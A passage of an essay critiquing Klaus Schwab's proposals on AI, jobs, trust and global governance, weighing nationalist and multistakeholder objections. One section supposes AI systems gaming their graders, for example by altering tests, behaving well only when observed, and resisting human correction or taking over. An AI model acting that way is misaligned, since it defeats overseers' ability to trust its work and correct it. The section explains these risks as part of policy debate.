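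Retraining is also poorly suited to the harm researchers have found. The young people companies aren't hiring have just finished their education, and another certificate won't give them the experience a first job used to provide. TIME summarises Schwab's March 2026 essay as a case for replacing retirement with phased transitions and advisory roles. Those changes would help experienced workers, who show no comparable gap in the payroll data.

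Schwab also doesn't say who should pay. His essays call for safety nets and widely shared benefits but don't propose a tax, a level of support or any change in who owns AI companies. In the Council for Inclusive Capitalism's *TIME op-ed* (2026), the council's founder, Lynn Forester de Rothschild, argues that US wealth has grown much faster through assets than through wages, and that ownership should be part of the AI economy from the start. If profits rise while wages stagnate, a retrained worker who owns no assets still misses most of the gain. A contributor to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (2026) objects more broadly that individual resilience can't make up for a system "structurally tilted against ordinary people".

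The Davos manifesto that Schwab promoted in 2019 did ask companies to pay their fair share of tax. But this was only a request, and stakeholder capitalism in general relies on managers to treat workers well without giving workers a way to make them do so. His July 2026 essay, "Can Corporations Survive the Age of AI?", makes this weakness harder to overlook. Its thesis, in TIME's summary, is that AI is changing "what a company fundamentally is". If companies come to need far fewer employees, strikes would threaten them less, and workers would depend even more on the goodwill of management.

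## Global cooperation on AI: Schwab's proposal and its critics

Schwab relies on goodwill between countries as much as within companies. He wants governments to agree on how to develop and use AI because he thinks rivalry will leave all of them worse off, but he says little about what should happen when one refuses.

### What he asks for

In his September 2024 essay for the World Economic Forum, Schwab calls for international frameworks to govern AI and other new technologies, responsible use of data, and a voice for every nation, however poor. In February 2024, he had told governments in Dubai to set ethical limits that keep AI from malicious uses, according to the World Governments Summit. When he returned a year later, he said that international efforts so far were "not enough" and that the world needed "a coordinated global process", as quoted in Arab News' *Governments need to regulate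 AI tech, says Klaus Schwab* (2025). He also wanted multistakeholder governance, in which businesses and civil society help make rules or standards alongside governments.

He starts from the fact that AI's effects cross borders. Kenya can ban AI-generated election fakes, for example, but it can't easily stop someone abroad from making them with a Californian company's model. He adds that no single actor can manage such problems. According to StationLM's transcript, he told Barden that political, economic, technological, social and environmental issues are now so interwoven that anyone solving a major global problem has to consider all five, which he thinks requires people from each field.

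The last step in Schwab's argument is that rivalry harms everyone. In his TIME essay of January 2025, he notes that the United States has historically led in new technologies and that China has made them a national priority. He admits that it is "tempting" to see this as a competition, but says that what matters is working together for the well-being of people everywhere, not which nation comes out ahead. This doesn't really answer those who believe that countries are in a race, because an American official could agree that humanity would do better with less rivalry and still want the United States to win.

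Whether Schwab's remedy could work depends on what the United States and China want. If each prefers a slower, safer pace as long as the other keeps to it, they are in what game theorists call an assurance game. They mainly need confidence in each other, and dialogue like that at Davos could provide some. If each would rather race ahead whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Talking doesn't solve that, because each side gains by breaking its promise, so an agreement would need inspections and penalties. Schwab writes as if the two countries were in an assurance game, but he doesn't argue that they are.

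### Why he puts trust first

Schwab (2024) had already taken trust as his theme in *Davos 2024*, where he presented open conversation as a way to restore it. He returned to the theme when he opened the 2025 meeting. According to the transcript in Grabien's *Klaus Schwab Says Society Doesn’t Trust WEF*, he spoke of an "erosion of trust in our society" and said that leaders could reverse it only by addressing people's "existential fears". He named the fears of marginalised people, of those who worry about the environment, and of those who expect to be left out of the Intelligent Age.

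His answer was "constructive optimism", his motto for the week. He asked his audience to stop merely reacting to crises, and the World Economic Forum reports that he urged governments, businesses, civil society and academics to work out solutions together. He didn't name an agreement he wanted them to reach. He said the world was looking for a new balance between global needs and national interests, but didn't say where he would strike it.

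A year later, in *The Fragile Foundations of the Intelligent Age* (TIME, January 2026), Schwab argued that social media and recommendation algorithms have split the public into groups that believe different things, and that generative AI makes it even harder to tell what is authentic. He said that people who share no facts can't settle their disagreements, so they stop trusting institutions, and governments then struggle to carry out even good policies. He saw the same problem between states: "When nations cannot agree on facts, cooperation becomes fragile." He called the loss of truth and trust "the central challenge" of the age. In a message before that month's Davos meeting, quoted in The Tribune's *Our societies face decline of truth, trust, says WEF founder Klaus Schwab* (2026), he said that without trust "we lose our capacity to act together".

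His book *Restoring Truth and Trust* came out the same month. It moves from this diagnosis to chapters on constructive optimism and stakeholder capitalism, and ends with two scenarios, one in which societies repair trust and one in which they don't. Schwab told Barden that he had tried to make both likely rather than extreme.

In the 2026 podcast *A Very Brief Interview with Klaus Schwab*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk made the good objection that many people distrust institutions because the institutions failed. He cited the financial crisis, the euro crisis, the refugee crisis of 2015 and the pandemic. Schwab replied that everyone makes mistakes and that the trouble now is that people choose their own truth. Both explanations can be true, but they call for different remedies. If Mounk is right, better information won't restore trust until institutions perform better.

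Schwab seems unsure how AI affects truth. In Johannesburg in May 2026, four months after warning about generative AI, he said he could "find out what the truth is" from Claude or ChatGPT if he made the effort, according to The Sociable. He may think that careful people will benefit while others get confused, though he doesn't say so.

Arms control is a bigger problem for the argument. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their ground-launched medium-range missiles, and by 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700. They didn't trust each other, so they sent inspectors. Trust makes agreements easier, but countries that can check each other's compliance need very little of it.

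### Who would make the rules

Schwab never says which body would write the rules for AI, what powers it would have, or how it would deal with a country that broke the rules. He told Barden that the rules have to be global, but that the world no longer has a shared platform for agreeing on them. In StationLM's transcript of the podcast, he suggests laws that governments keep correcting as the technology changes, and "sandboxes" in which they first try out a rule on a small scale. These suggestions are sensible, since a parliament can take years to pass a law that is then out of date. But somebody needs the authority to revise the law or run the sandbox, and no one has that authority worldwide.

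In the same interview he said that standards struck him as cold, and that it matters more to give individuals ethical attitudes that lead them to behave well without being told to. This seems at odds with his call for international frameworks, which exist mainly because some people and governments don't behave well on their own.

He also leaves out an existing treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a binding convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024, 19 days before his essay appeared. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed it the day it opened. The convention has weak enforcement and lets states choose how far to apply it to private companies, but it would have been an obvious place to start.

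The AI Governance Alliance is the nearest thing to a working model of what Schwab wants. The World Economic Forum (2023) launched it in June 2023, while he was chairman, with backing from Microsoft, Google, Meta and IBM. Its aims were safe systems, sustainable applications, and sound governance and regulation. The steering committee shown on the World Economic Forum's *Our Partners* page has 15 members. Ten come from companies, including two from Google, and two are professors. The other three are ministers from Rwanda, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. No member represents a civil society organisation or the government of the US, China or any European country.

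The Alliance has since dropped "Governance" from its name. The World Economic Forum's *AI Global Alliance* page now puts adopting AI, transforming industries and strengthening "national competitiveness" at the top of its description, though it still has a track on regulation and another on technical guardrails. Schwab left the Forum in April 2025 and may have had nothing to do with the change. The timeline in the World Economic Forum's *About the AI Global Alliance* runs to June 2026 and consists almost entirely of reports and playbooks. The World Economic Forum's *Generative AI Governance* (2024), for example, has sections on power imbalances and on including poorer countries. Such reports may be useful, but a company can ignore all of them without penalty.

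### Should the nation come first?

Donald Trump addressed the same Davos meeting by video two days after Schwab's opening speech. He promised to make the United States "the world capital of artificial intelligence and crypto" and threatened tariffs on companies that made their products elsewhere. His vice-president, JD Vance, set out the position more fully at the AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, the same day that Schwab, in Dubai, called for a coordinated global process. Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". About 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration, but the United States did not.

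The case for this position is stronger than Schwab acknowledges. AI has military uses, so falling behind in it could endanger a country in a way that falling behind in solar panels would not. Rules restrain only the countries that obey them, and compliance is hard to check because satellites can't count AI models as they can missile silos. If a democracy slows down and an authoritarian state secretly doesn't, the democracy becomes weaker and the world is no safer. The leading country will also have the most influence over any later rules, so a government that wants good rules has a reason to get ahead first.

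Britain also refused to sign in Paris, but for almost the opposite reason. It said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal properly with national security. The same criticism applies to Schwab's essays.

The national case is weaker than its supporters suggest, though, because rivals can agree on a specific danger and still compete. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and neither gave up any commercial advantage by doing so. Most countries also can't win the race. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), part of a Cambridge project that disputes the "AI arms race" narrative, looks to regional governance as an alternative to great-power competition. For a country like Brazil or Indonesia, common rules with its neighbours may be worth more than picking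 a side.

### Do companies get power without accountability?

In 2023 Schwab said that some technology companies had become superpowers, according to Gulf News' *WGS 2023* (2023). Harris Gleckman, a sociologist and former UN official, thinks this is a reason for governments to keep control of the decisions, though it could also be a reason to include the companies in the discussions.

Gleckman (2016) wrote *Multi-stakeholder Governance* for the Transnational Institute, a network of activist scholars. The essay examines the Global Redesign Initiative, a project that Schwab helped to lead in 2009 and 2010. The initiative proposed that coalitions of companies, willing governments and other groups tackle global problems without waiting for every state to agree. Bodies made up of governments would remain at the core of the system, but would be "sometimes not the most crucial" part of it.

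Gleckman objects that nobody can hold such a coalition to account. The organiser chooses the members, and tends to choose people who already agree with the approach. Executives and campaigners who are said to represent business or the public seldom have a mandate to do so. The coalition may have no published voting rules and no liability for harm, and members can leave when it suits them. Voters can remove a government, and a state that breaks a treaty is responsible under international law, but neither remedy applies to a coalition of this kind.

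The UN's member states had agreed on a goal of "affordable, reliable, sustainable, and modern energy for all". In a later paper, *Multistakeholderism*, Gleckman (2023) writes that a multistakeholder body set up to pursue this goal left the word "affordable" out of its terms of reference. A similar group on AI could define "safe" to cover everything its members already sold. Gleckman wants governments to regulate AI among themselves. Many campaigners share his worry. Common Dreams (2019) reported that some 200 groups protested when the UN signed a partnership agreement with the Forum in 2019.

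Defenders reply that governments can't write good rules for AI without the people who build it. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Multistakeholderism* (2019) argues that multistakeholder bodies bring together activists, engineers, funders and researchers, with different ways of thinking and different knowledge. Global Partners Digital's *Opening Multilateralism* (2025) says that lasting rules require such expertise, and points out that the internet developed under this kind of governance. Meetings run by governments don't necessarily include more voices, either. The international AI summits have given civil society and academics only a limited role, according to Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*.

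Gleckman objects to companies making decisions, not to their giving advice, so the two sides are closer than they sound. Schwab told Barden that everyone affected should help prepare decisions. That would be compatible with governments having the final say, but he hasn't said they should keep it. Near the end of their conversation, Mounk asked Schwab which stakeholders a company should put first and who decides. Schwab said he had a migraine and stopped, and his team later said he didn't wish to continue.

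One of Gleckman's proposals, that governments adopt a convention with rules for multistakeholder groups, would help here. His later paper adds that the groups should publish their members, funding and conflicts of interest. Schwab could accept all of this without giving up anything he has asked for.

### Is loss of control the bigger danger?

Some AI researchers think Schwab worries about the wrong risks. Developers train AI systems by rewarding outputs that score well. A system can score well by doing the task or by fooling whoever grades it, and if the grader doesn't notice, training rewards both equally. For example, a coding model might fix a bug, or it might alter the test that detects it. More capable systems are better at fooling graders, and they may behave well only when the situation looks like a test. At some point a system might act against human intentions and prevent people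 from correcting it.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *‘Sock puppets’* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that we don't know how to control it. If they are right, Schwab's priorities are in the wrong order, because sharing AI fairly among nations assumes that people still control it, and the 10 to 15 years he gives societies to adapt would be far too long.

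Schwab has mentioned this danger. In Dubai in February 2023 he said that without shared global policies, new technologies "will escape our power to master", according to The Sociable's *Fourth industrial revolution could ‘escape our power to master’* (2023). Two months later he and Cathy Li, the Forum's head of AI, wrote in an article carried by the Khaleej Times that generative AI systems "may even pose existential risks to humankind". They gave existential risks one sentence and wrote much more about jobs, bias and inequality.

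The warning then disappeared from his main texts. His September 2024 and TIME essays don't discuss loss of control. In the Davos speech he mentioned "unprecedented risks for humanity" without naming them, and none of the "existential fears" he listed is a fear of AI itself. In Dubai in February 2025 he said that governments shouldn't regulate AI like nuclear technology, because it is an "enabling technology". This is a poor reason, since nuclear technology enables medicine and electricity too, and the international agency that promotes those uses also inspects for weapons. By the time he spoke to Barden, he was describing both people who predict a machine takeover and people who promise that AI will solve everything as "gurus" who leave the public confused.

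There is still a good defence of Schwab's call for cooperation. Christiano's three years is one expert's judgement, and other experts think a takeover much less likely. More importantly, anyone who takes the danger seriously needs international cooperation even more than Schwab does, because a company or country that slows down alone may let a less careful one take the lead. Schwab made this connection himself in 2023, when he said he expected technologies to escape human mastery if countries failed to act together. But an agreement on ethical principles and wider access wouldn't stop a dangerous training run. It would need measures that might, such as limits on computing power, tests before release and inspections.

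### What governments have done

The United Nations has come closest to giving every country a voice. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The first Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026, and one of its four themes was the gap in skills and computing power between rich and poor countries, according to IMA's *Geneva's AI governance week and the conflicts of interest running through it*. This cooperation is close to what Schwab asked for, but it is weak. The panel summarises research but can't prescribe policy, and neither body covers military AI. Six months before the Dialogue met, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) was still proposing priorities for it. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the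 United States was one of only two countries to vote against.

The AI summits have continued from Bletchley Park in 2023 through Seoul and Paris to New Delhi in February 2026, where more than 80 countries endorsed a declaration. This time both the United States and China signed, but the commitments were voluntary, and the US delegation repeated that it rejected global governance of AI. Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027.

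US chip controls are a clear example of fragmentation. Chinese companies had been avoiding export restrictions by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that, since 19 November 2026, advanced chips have needed a US licence if the data centre using them supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it can no longer rent chips abroad at all, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Supporters of national advantage can fairly say that the policy works, but it also gives China another reason to build its own chips and to doubt American offers of cooperation.

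The US government has also started to examine models before their release, but this cooperation is only between one government and its own companies. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework that gives officials access to top models up to 30 days early. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. Governments can therefore impose rules on AI companies quickly without a multistakeholder process. But other countries whose citizens use the same models have no say in the US system. In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about how it works, according to *Trump Administration Refuses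 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026).
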